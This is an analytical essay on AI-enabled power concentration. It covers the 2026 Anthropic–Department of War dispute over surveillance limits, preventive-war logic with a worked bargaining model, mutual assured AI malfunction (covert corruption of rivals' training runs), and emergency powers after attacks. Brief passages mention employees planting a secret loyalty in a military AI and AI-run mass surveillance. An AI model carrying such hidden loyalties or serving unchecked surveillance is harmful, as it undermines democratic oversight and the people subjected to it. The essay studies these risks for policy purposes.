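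A ruling party with two-thirds of the seats in parliament could pass a law that lets an AI read all private messages and bars anyone to whom it gives a low loyalty score from standing for office. Parliament could follow the correct procedure, and judges appointed by the party could uphold the law. If misuse means illegal use and "illegitimate" only means illegal, this would be neither misuse nor a power grab, a conclusion most people outside the party would find absurd.

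Judging misuse by the developer's intent, as DeepMind's definition does, would often give a private company the final say over what a government may do. Misuse could also be judged by human rights or some other moral standard that rulers cannot repeal. This seems to me closest to what people mean when they call a government's surveillance misuse, but they disagree about which uses violate such a standard.

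Power concentration is easier to judge without settling whether the loyalty law was justified, because we can ask who could still stop or reverse the government's decisions. Since the law passed, opposition candidates can't stand for election and the courts won't help them, so power is more concentrated than before. A supporter could accept this and still think the law was justified.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

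In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a legal dispute over who sets the rules. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two prohibitions. Both were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the department used Claude.

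Anthropic had different reasons for its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and argued that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's AI isn't reliable enough, but wrote that they may one day prove critical for national defence and offered to help make them more reliable. The objection to surveillance is chiefly about power, while the objection to weapons is chiefly about accidents, such as an unreliable drone attacking the wrong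 village.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post quoted by the news outlet Zeale that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it was only asking to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

Parnell and Amodei could both be right about the law if they meant different things by "mass surveillance". Tapping everybody's phone is illegal, but analysing data the government has bought may not be. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, pointed out that the department could also revise its own policies to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance systems.

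On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth presented Anthropic as the party grabbing power, writing that its true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide the fate of the armed forces.

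In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a more measured case for the government on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that the military can't be sure what it may do with a vital system if the vendor keeps control over lawful uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave an example. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction.

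This argument is somewhat persuasive, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Amodei agreed that the department, and not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond the limits in its usage policy.

On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process, and that Hegseth's designation violated the statute he relied on. The department remained free to choose another supplier. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department over a separate designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate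 Claude’s design" to stop it from performing authorised national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The district court had noted that Anthropic cannot alter a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new model first.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

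The two sides were arguing about permission for future uses, so the dispute isn't an example of a government using AI to seize power. The rulings also didn't settle whether legal AI surveillance would be misuse. But the dispute does show how a company may replace the soldier who refuses an order. If AI does the soldier's work, a company can act as a check on the government by refusing to supply it for some purposes. This check is weak if a competitor will supply the AI instead, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. It is weaker still if the government can punish a company for refusing. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the appeals ruling exposes US companies to such punishment.

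A company that could veto military operations would also have great power, and few people could hold it to account. Legislation would avoid some of this problem. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted by ASIS International, thinks Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A future Congress could repeal those limits, but only with a majority vote, whereas an official can change a department's policy with a memo.

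### If only small actors can misuse AI

Since so much state misuse concerns power, one could classify all of it as power concentration and reserve "misuse" for terrorists, criminals and other small actors. This would group dangers that have similar remedies. For example, keeping dangerous AI away from the public helps against a lone attacker but not against a president who already has access.

The objection is that "misuse" would then leave out some of the most capable misusers. The revenge attack on the hospitals would have to go under power concentration, where it doesn't fit, or be left off the list. A reader who saw misuse ranked near the bottom might also conclude that deliberate harm with AI was a minor problem, when the author had only moved the worst cases to another heading.

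An actor's size is also a poor guide to whether it is trying to seize power. Five employees who give a military AI a secret loyalty may be planning to take over a state. Remedies are also hard to sort by the size of the actor. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so.

A more precise rule would move misuse to power concentration only if it is meant to gain or keep control, whoever commits it. The case of the five employees would then count under power concentration, and the attack on the hospitals would stay under misuse. But governments seldom announce that they are trying to gain or keep control. A surveillance system that a government buys to find terrorists can also find its political opponents, and outsiders may not learn which purpose the government had in mind until it starts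 making arrests.

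## Can fear that a rival will dominate through AI cause a war?

Foreign governments also have trouble telling what another state's AI is for, and they may have more to lose if they guess wrong. A neighbour building AI that could defeat every other army may mean no harm, but by the time other states know whether it does, they may be too weak to resist. They might therefore start a preventive war, attacking now because they expect to be weaker later.

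### Why a promise may not help

War is so destructive that two governments would generally both do better to strike a bargain. If both expect the stronger side to win about 80% of the time, they could divide whatever they are disputing in roughly that proportion and avoid the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that some such bargain exists under very broad conditions, and found two main reasons why rational leaders might still miss it. A state may hide how strong or determined it is in the hope of a better deal, and its rival may then misjudge it. Or there may be a commitment problem, where both sides know what a fair bargain would be but one of them can't credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger.

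In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that most formal research on war had focused on hidden information, which explains some wars badly. In the 1930s Britain was very unsure what Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident of his aims and less willing to accept them. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, learning more should have made a settlement easier.

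Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that the rising and declining states in a preventive war would both prefer a deal to fighting, with the rising state guaranteeing not to exploit its future strength. But both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. A state that leads in AI could promise never to use its lead against the others, but no court could enforce the promise, and the leader who made it might be out of office within four years.

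Powell found the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future strength, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. Advanced AI chips could be another example. A state that gives them up to avoid a war will have weaker AI in the next crisis, and its rival can then demand more.

### A worked example

Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 in every period, such as the revenue from a disputed sea. One of them is declining because its rival will soon have much better AI. If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of taking the whole prize for good. Fighting also loses it the equivalent of 0.1 per period, so war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per period on average.

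If it waits, the most the rising state can give it is the whole prize for one period. After that the rising state has its better AI, and will hand over only as much as the declining state could get by fighting at that point. This is the declining state's later chance of winning, *p*, minus the cost of 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9, which means that a payoff next period is worth 90% of the same payoff now. The current period then makes up a tenth of the value of the whole future, so waiting is worth at most

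$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (p - 0.1).$$

If AI will cut the declining state's chance of winning to 0.2, waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 and war is worth 0.5, so the state fights. If its chance will fall only to 0.55, waiting is worth up to 0.1 + 0.405 = 0.505, and the rising state can offer enough to keep the peace. The declining state fights if its chance will fall below about 0.544.

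The war in the first case is wasteful because a permanent split of 0.55 to 0.45 would leave both states better off than fighting. The rising state has only a 0.4 chance of winning if they fight today, so it would gladly promise this split. But the declining state knows that once the rising state's AI arrived, the rising state could cut the declining state's share to 0.1 without provoking a war.

The example assumes that both states know all the numbers, care only about average payoffs, and can't fight again after one of them has won. It also assumes that the shift in power happens once, within a single period, and that the declining state can't use what it receives in the first period to slow its decline. This last assumption matters a lot for AI because if the rising state handed over computing power or access to its models instead of money, the declining state's later chance of winning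 might not fall so far.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the same fall from 0.6 to 0.2 happened in ten steps of 0.04, the declining state would never fight, because the rising state could make up for each small loss. After the first step, for example, waiting is worth up to 0.514. More generally, Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war, and people who expect AI to improve very fast are predicting a shift of this kind.

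The declining state might fight even if its leaders aren't certain it will decline. Suppose they think the rival's AI will either cut their chance of winning to 0.2 or make no difference. With these numbers, they would fight if they thought the bad outcome was more than about 14% likely.

Powell also describes a reason for war that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring an attack costs money every year, and a state may prefer to fight once if it expects this to be cheaper than arming forever. An endless race to match a rival's data centres and defences could therefore lead to war even if neither side pulled ahead.

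### The RAND study of preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered how strong these pressures would be in a race for AGI, here meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They examined the political effects of AGI without predicting whether anybody will build it.

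Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark, quotes the framework's four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well the available kinds of attack would work, what those attacks would cost, and whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. The first three correspond to the fall to *p*, the 0.6 chance of success and the cost of 0.1 in the worked example. The example takes the fourth for granted by assuming that the rising state will press its advantage as far as it can. A government that trusted its rival not to do so would have much less reason to attack. A government would also have little reason to attack if bombing its rival's data centres would delay the rival by only three months.

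Burdette and Demelash find that the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to build it will keep its lead. The danger therefore depends on what leaders believe, and they could be wrong.

They judge from an analysis of three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a preventive attack is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A state with the only AGI would be weaker later if a rival caught up, just as a state that is behind would be if its rival gained a monopoly. But the leading state's AGI might also reduce its losses in an attack and make success more likely. If such a war happened, power would already be somewhat concentrated, and the attacker would be fighting to keep it that way.

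*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It concludes, more pessimistically than the RAND study, that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Both could be right, since even a low probability of war between nuclear powers is a significant risk.

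*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This is some evidence that such beliefs affect what people recommend, but participants didn't have to live with any retaliation, so a real president might be more cautious.

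Clark concludes from the study that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, even though it seems obviously right to explain this.

### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that countries' readiness to attack each other's AI projects could prevent a war. They expect major powers to deter one another from bidding for dominance through AI, and call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Suppose one country plans to train a system that would leave every other country at its mercy. If it starts, a rival that finds out can secretly corrupt the training run. If that fails, the rival can openly attack the data centre's software, and as a last resort it can use missiles. The first country can foresee this, so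 it doesn't start.

This kind of deterrence is meant to prevent power concentration by threatening acts that could start a war. Depending on how well the threat works, it could reduce both dangers, or it could lower the risk of power concentration while raising the risk of war.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts the threat would work, and restates objections he first made with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. The threat isn't believable, he argues, because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither country would know when to carry it out, since intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable and there is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck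 could also prevent the strike. Mazarr's most serious worry is a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and may go to war over a misreading.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate the charge of warmongering. They reply that they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, and that they no more advocate attacks than Cold War analysts advocated nuclear war. They argue that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other's AI, and that the task is to turn this into a stable system. This is a fair reply to the charge, but it doesn't show that the system would be stable, and they acknowledge that it would have to be "carefully maintained".

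Their ladder of options partly answers the objection about hundreds of targets, because corrupting one important training run doesn't require an air campaign. But the gentler options work only while AI projects are vulnerable to them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable. It also argues that deterrence would probably slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side would need to be able to see enough of the other's work, as well as sabotage it. A government that puts its data centres underground to protect them from missiles also makes it harder for others to check that it isn't seeking dominance.

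RAND researchers have since looked for ways to reduce this pressure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so as to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead. In the worked example, these measures would raise the declining state's later chance of winning from 0.2 towards 0.55, so that it could wait instead of attacking. Mazarr proposes a similar approach, but would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to work, as the theory of commitment problems would predict.

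Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want AI projects that can survive an attack, whereas MAIM depends on projects that a rival can sabotage. Resilience seems the better choice if the main danger is a panicked first strike. It is less attractive if the main danger is that one country really will achieve dominance, because it removes the easiest ways of stopping that country.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the race between the United States and China as a series of games. He began with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage even though economic growth would be highest if they cooperated. The incentives became worse when he added sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. He found conditions for cooperation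 only after adding dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI. Root's sabotage equilibrium is close to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, but much less peaceful. The result depends on the payoffs he chose, so it doesn't show how real governments will behave.

AI infrastructure has already been attacked. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though it did so as part of an ongoing war with the United States and not to stop AGI. In August *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended that US officials rehearse deciding whether and how to intervene if China came close to building AGI. The report also raised the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres. Critics widely condemned this as reckless, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US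 Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

### Reasons to doubt the link

Great powers have often passed up the chance to fight before a rival grew stronger. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons, and China before its first nuclear test in 1964, but the United States did neither. Preventive attacks on much weaker states are easier to find, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But fear of losing ground has sometimes led great powers to fight each other. Germany risked war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing strength, and Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because it expected its position to get worse.

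Leaders may also doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive lead. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might be slow or not worthwhile. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment when a rival must act or lose. If he is right, the shift in power will look more like the ten small steps in the example than the single large one. But *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains how a small lead could grow quickly. The first group to automate AI research could use its AI to build better AI, and use that to pull further ahead.

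Mazarr sees no sign that either government is close to panic. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. CNAS reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. These attitudes could change quickly after a dramatic breakthrough.

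It isn't clear whether uncertainty makes an attack more likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that leaders who don't know what AGI will do may fear the worst, or may be reluctant to take a great risk because of a danger they can't measure. In a collection of essays, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI would be the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because he thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security.

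Nuclear weapons may be the best reason to expect peace. In the same collection, Fearon, whose 1995 paper described the commitment problem, argues that AGI wouldn't change much between well-armed nuclear states. To dominate one of them, a country would need a first strike that destroyed all its nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. A perfect missile defence would encourage the other side to deliver its bombs by some other means, such as smuggling them across the border. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

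Nuclear weapons make waiting less dangerous for the declining state, because a rival with better AI still can't conquer it, and they make fighting far more destructive. In the worked example, if war destroyed more than half of the prize, the declining state would do better by taking the whole prize for one period and getting nothing afterwards than by fighting. A nuclear war would surely destroy much more than half.

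Fearon admits that a big enough leap in AI, such as highly effective mind control, would defeat his argument. He also expects states to respond to smaller improvements in first-strike capability with countermeasures that are themselves dangerous. In a severe crisis, each side might then attack first because it feared the other was about to.

Mueller's essay in the collection focuses on what governments believe, since a government that expects its rival to achieve a disarming strike may act on that expectation even if such a strike is technically impossible. Nuclear weapons also may not deter some attacks, such as hacking a training run or murdering a few researchers, because a nuclear response would be disproportionate and the victim may not know whom to blame. But Mueller notes that an attack small enough to hide may do too little damage to be worth the risk. A deliberate great-power war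 over AI therefore seems unlikely as long as nuclear deterrence looks secure to both sides. Limited sabotage is easier to imagine, and a large war may be most likely to start if one side misjudges how much the other will tolerate.

### A war over something that never happens

A government that starts a preventive war acts on a forecast, which may be wrong. Suppose a government destroys its rival's largest data centres because it expects the rival to dominate the world within two years. The rival retaliates and two million people die. It later emerges that the rival's AI project was failing and would never have given anyone such power. Fear of power concentration would then have caused a war even though no such concentration occurred. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a partial parallel, since the United States and its allies justified it largely by weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned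 out not to have.

If a state attacks a rival because it expects the rival to dominate through AI, that dominance may never happen, either because the forecast was wrong or because the attack prevented it. Historians might never be able to tell which. It would then be hard to say whether the war should count as a harm of power concentration or only as a harm of war.

Preventing dominance and preventing a war over dominance therefore call for somewhat different measures. A country could pass good laws against abusing its AI, but they wouldn't reassure a rival that didn't trust them. Foreign inspectors might do more to prevent war, even if they didn't change what the country could do. Boasting about a decisive lead raises the risk of war even if the lead doesn't exist.

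### When rivalry and war concentrate power

Rivalry can also concentrate power, even without a war. A government that fears falling behind may take over its AI companies, merge their projects and keep the results secret. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, a forum post about AI that makes attack easier than defence, predicts that the United States and China will nationalise the first laboratories to reach superintelligence. The two governments might then stop everyone else from getting it, which could protect the world from some very dangerous weapons but would leave the rest of humanity at their mercy. In the exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, the more aggressive responses would also have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures, which exist partly to let other officials object.

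The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for centralising a technology in wartime. From 1942 the US Army ran the Manhattan Project in such secrecy that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Some of this centralisation was temporary. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in peacetime, and in 1946 Congress handed the programme to a civilian commission instead. But the same law gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs and reactors. Congress let private companies own reactors under licence only from 1954, and nuclear fuel only from 1964. The president can still order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent.

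The United States therefore undid the commercial part of the monopoly over about two decades, while the president kept control over the weapons. This was largely because the rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the government a reason to keep its wartime powers after the Second World War. A race for AI might not have a clear end either. AI companies would have more to gain from winning back their independence than anybody had in the nuclear industry of 1946, because AI already has many customers. But the atomic scientists' campaign had some force because the government needed them, and a government whose obedient AI did its research would have less reason to listen to such a campaign.

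Conquest concentrates power more directly, because the victor gains control of the loser's territory and government. Fearon expects AGI to help states seize territory from opponents that lack nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. One such conquest wouldn't give anyone power that nobody else could check, since other great powers would remain and the victor's parliament or courts might still restrain its leaders. That would take a series of conquests, or a war that also removed the restraints at home.

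War can break up power too. The First World War brought down the emperors of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, who had all hoped to come out of it stronger. In Russia, the tsar's fall led within a few years to a one-party dictatorship that held more power over its citizens than he had.

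## Do catastrophic attacks lead governments to centralise power?

A government can gain something like wartime powers without fighting another state. Suppose terrorists use obedient AI to design a pathogen that kills 200,000 people in one country. Within a month, parliament passes a law that lets the government use AI to read all private messages and lets the police hold suspects for a year without trial. There are no further attacks, but parliament keeps renewing the law. Six years later the government uses it to jail the leaders of the main opposition party, and no court will release them.

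A catastrophic attack leads to unchecked government power only if three things follow: the government takes new powers, keeps them after the emergency, and escapes checks on their use. Suppose, using invented figures, that governments took new powers after 90% of such attacks, kept them past the emergency in half of those cases, and escaped all checks in a tenth of the cases where they kept the powers. Then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5% of attacks would end in unchecked power. Governments could therefore take new powers after nearly every attack and still seldom become dictatorships.

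### Do governments take new powers after an attack?

Terrorism seems to make governments more likely to declare a state of emergency, which lets them set aside some of the usual rules and rights. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency when there were more terrorist incidents. Repression generally rose substantially after they did. Governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, perhaps because they expected voters to disapprove.

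Countries already under a state of emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. This could mean that states of emergency don't prevent attacks, or that governments declare them when they have good reason to expect more violence. Repression may also provoke terrorism. Partly for this reason, Bjørnskov and Voigt's book *State of Emergency* treats terrorist attacks separately from natural disasters, since a government's behaviour can affect whether terrorists attack but not whether a hurricane arrives.

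*Assessing the effect of international terrorism on civil liberties* (Adam and Tsavou, 2024) uses data from 1972 to 2018 to compare civil liberties after an international terrorist attack with an estimate of what they would have been without it, allowing for trends already under way. Democracies restricted civil liberties after attacks, but autocracies respected them more two to ten years later, so the link between attacks and restrictions doesn't hold for all governments.

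Democracies also differ in how attacks affect their civil liberties. *Terrorism, Civil Liberties, and Political Rights* (Hunter, 2016) analysed attacks in 48 democracies from 1971 onwards. In Jagwire's *A study in terror*, Hunter reports "a definite hit to civil liberties" in less consolidated democracies, whereas liberties grew after an attack in some other countries. Hunter attributes this growth to people realising their freedoms are in danger and defending them.

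It isn't clear how much a well-drafted constitution helps. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that in mostly autocratic Muslim countries, governments were more likely to increase repression after attacks if the constitution gave them more discretion in emergencies. But *Is Constitutionalized Media Freedom only Window Dressing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that neither explicit protection for the media nor guarantees of independent courts reduced the loss of press freedom after attacks. Their later study of counterterrorism laws, *Much Ado about Nothing?* (2025), concluded that the attacks themselves, rather than legislation or constitutional constraints, drive what governments do.

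The same country can react very differently to two attacks. In a book on why only some governments limit liberties after terrorism, Gabriel Rubin points out that the United States took a year to pass a major counterterrorism law after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a divided Congress passed the far more sweeping Patriot Act in a month and a half.

Attacks may lead to power passing to soldiers who overthrow the government, rather than to the government itself. Soldiers carried out two coups in Burkina Faso in 2022 and justified both by citing the failure to contain jihadist groups. Support for military rule there rose from 42% in 2012 to 70% in 2022. To test whether terrorism was a cause, *Terrorism & Democracy in Burkina-Faso* (Zagré, 2025) compares people in districts where attacks succeeded with those in districts where attacks failed, assuming that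 success was largely a matter of chance. Successful attacks made people more favourable to military rule and less favourable to democracy, and the effect faded after about three years. That may be long enough for soldiers to take power, which they can then keep without staying popular.

### How long do the powers last?

Adam and Tsavou found that democracies still had weaker civil liberties up to eight years after an attack. Most governments leave office sooner than that, so a power that one party creates will often pass to its opponents. In *Law, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Terrorism*, Douglas compares the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and finds that national governments often gain powers because of the pressure to respond quickly, and that these powers may outlast the fear that produced them.

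In their book, Bjørnskov and Voigt find that countries take longer to return to normal if declaring an emergency gives the executive a lot of extra power. One possible reason is that leaders who have more power to lose resist ending the emergency more. Another is that countries give their leaders more power in worse crises, which take longer to end. The first explanation would matter more for AI, because a government that had used an emergency to install obedient AI throughout its police and intelligence services would have a lot of power to lose.

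Governments sometimes give powers back. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair's government wanted the police to be able to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. Members of Blair's own party helped defeat the proposal, and Parliament settled on 28 days, twice the previous limit. In 2011 a new government returned the limit to 14 days, which took little more than letting an order lapse. A surveillance system might be much harder to reverse after an AI has read everybody's messages for six years, because the government could switch the system off and still know who its opponents were.

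### When do the powers become unchecked?

The last step of the chain, from measures such as 28-day detention to dictatorship, has the least direct evidence. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their earlier article for Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), put the figure at 59% and explained the method. They used the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down, then checked whether decline was more common under an emergency, accounting for factors such as economic development and inequality.

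A 75% increase may still leave the absolute risk small. For example, if a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would raise this to 3.5%. But in the 2019 version, 86% of the democracies that declined substantially during an emergency went on to collapse.

These figures cover emergencies of every kind, so they don't measure the effect of terrorism. Some of the leaders involved were probably looking for a reason to take more power. Rafael Trujillo used a hurricane in 1930 to seize bank accounts and impose martial law on the Dominican Republic, and then ruled for decades. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs.

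It is also hard to tell how much the Reichstag fire contributed to Hitler's dictatorship. The day after an arsonist burned down the German parliament in February 1933, the government issued a decree suspending freedom of speech, assembly and the press, which stayed in force until 1945. Hitler was already chancellor and wanted a dictatorship, so without the fire he would probably have found another excuse. An attack is less dangerous when a country's leaders don't want unlimited power, although their successors might.

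A comparative study of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey also finds a clear link between emergencies and democratic erosion, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary*. When South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament got past the troops around the building and voted it down within about three hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Obedient AI would have carried out those orders fully, so past rates of democratic collapse may understate the danger in a country that has automated its security forces.

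### The United States after 2001 and Japan after 1995

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days later, according to the research project Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies. Presidents of both parties renewed the emergency every year for more than two decades. Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 and put a single director over the intelligence agencies in 2004. The National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

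The attacks also led to wars. Within a week Congress had authorised the president to use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. Bush invaded Afghanistan that October, and later presidents used the same authorisation against groups that hadn't existed in 2001. Congress authorised the 2003 invasion of Iraq separately. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but winning support for the invasion would have been much harder without them. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2021 that the wars after September 2001 had directly killed about 900,000 people, roughly 300 times as many as the attacks.

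The first three steps of the chain therefore happened in the United States, but the fourth did not. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in court, and the opposition won the presidency. Congress ended the phone programme's bulk collection in 2015, two years after a contractor, Edward Snowden, revealed the programme. These checks were slow, and the programme lasted as long as it did because hardly anybody knew about it.

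Japan reacted much more mildly to the sarin attack of March 1995 and did not go to war. Police raided the premises of the group responsible, Aum Shinrikyo, two days later and arrested its leader in May. A court removed the group's legal status as a religious organisation. The government then asked an independent commission to disband Aum under a law against subversion, but the commission refused in January 1997 because it no longer considered the group a sufficient threat. In 1999 parliament did give the authorities lasting but narrow powers to monitor and inspect groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder.

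Two cases are too few to show why the responses differed. The September 2001 attacks killed about 200 times as many people as the attack on Tokyo. The Tokyo attackers were in Japan, where the police could arrest them, while a foreign government was protecting al-Qaeda's leaders. Japan's constitution also renounced war, and many Japanese remembered how the police had used their powers before 1945. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed two million people would be far deadlier than either attack, and it might be impossible to tell who had released the pathogen.

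### When attacks could destroy civilisation

If a technology threatened to devastate civilisation, governments might reasonably adopt measures they would reject today. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

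The paper illustrates this with "easy nukes". Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If people could make one from glass, metal and a battery, states could not keep the method secret for long or remove the materials, and a few people would destroy cities even if they died doing it. AI that could guide anybody through making a pathogen might create a similar situation.

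According to Bostrom, the present world is vulnerable because states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can make states cooperate on vital matters, and people have very diverse motives. The motives of billions of people are hard to change, so the remaining options are policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and, if something looks suspicious, alerts an officer, who can send a drone or the police. If this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

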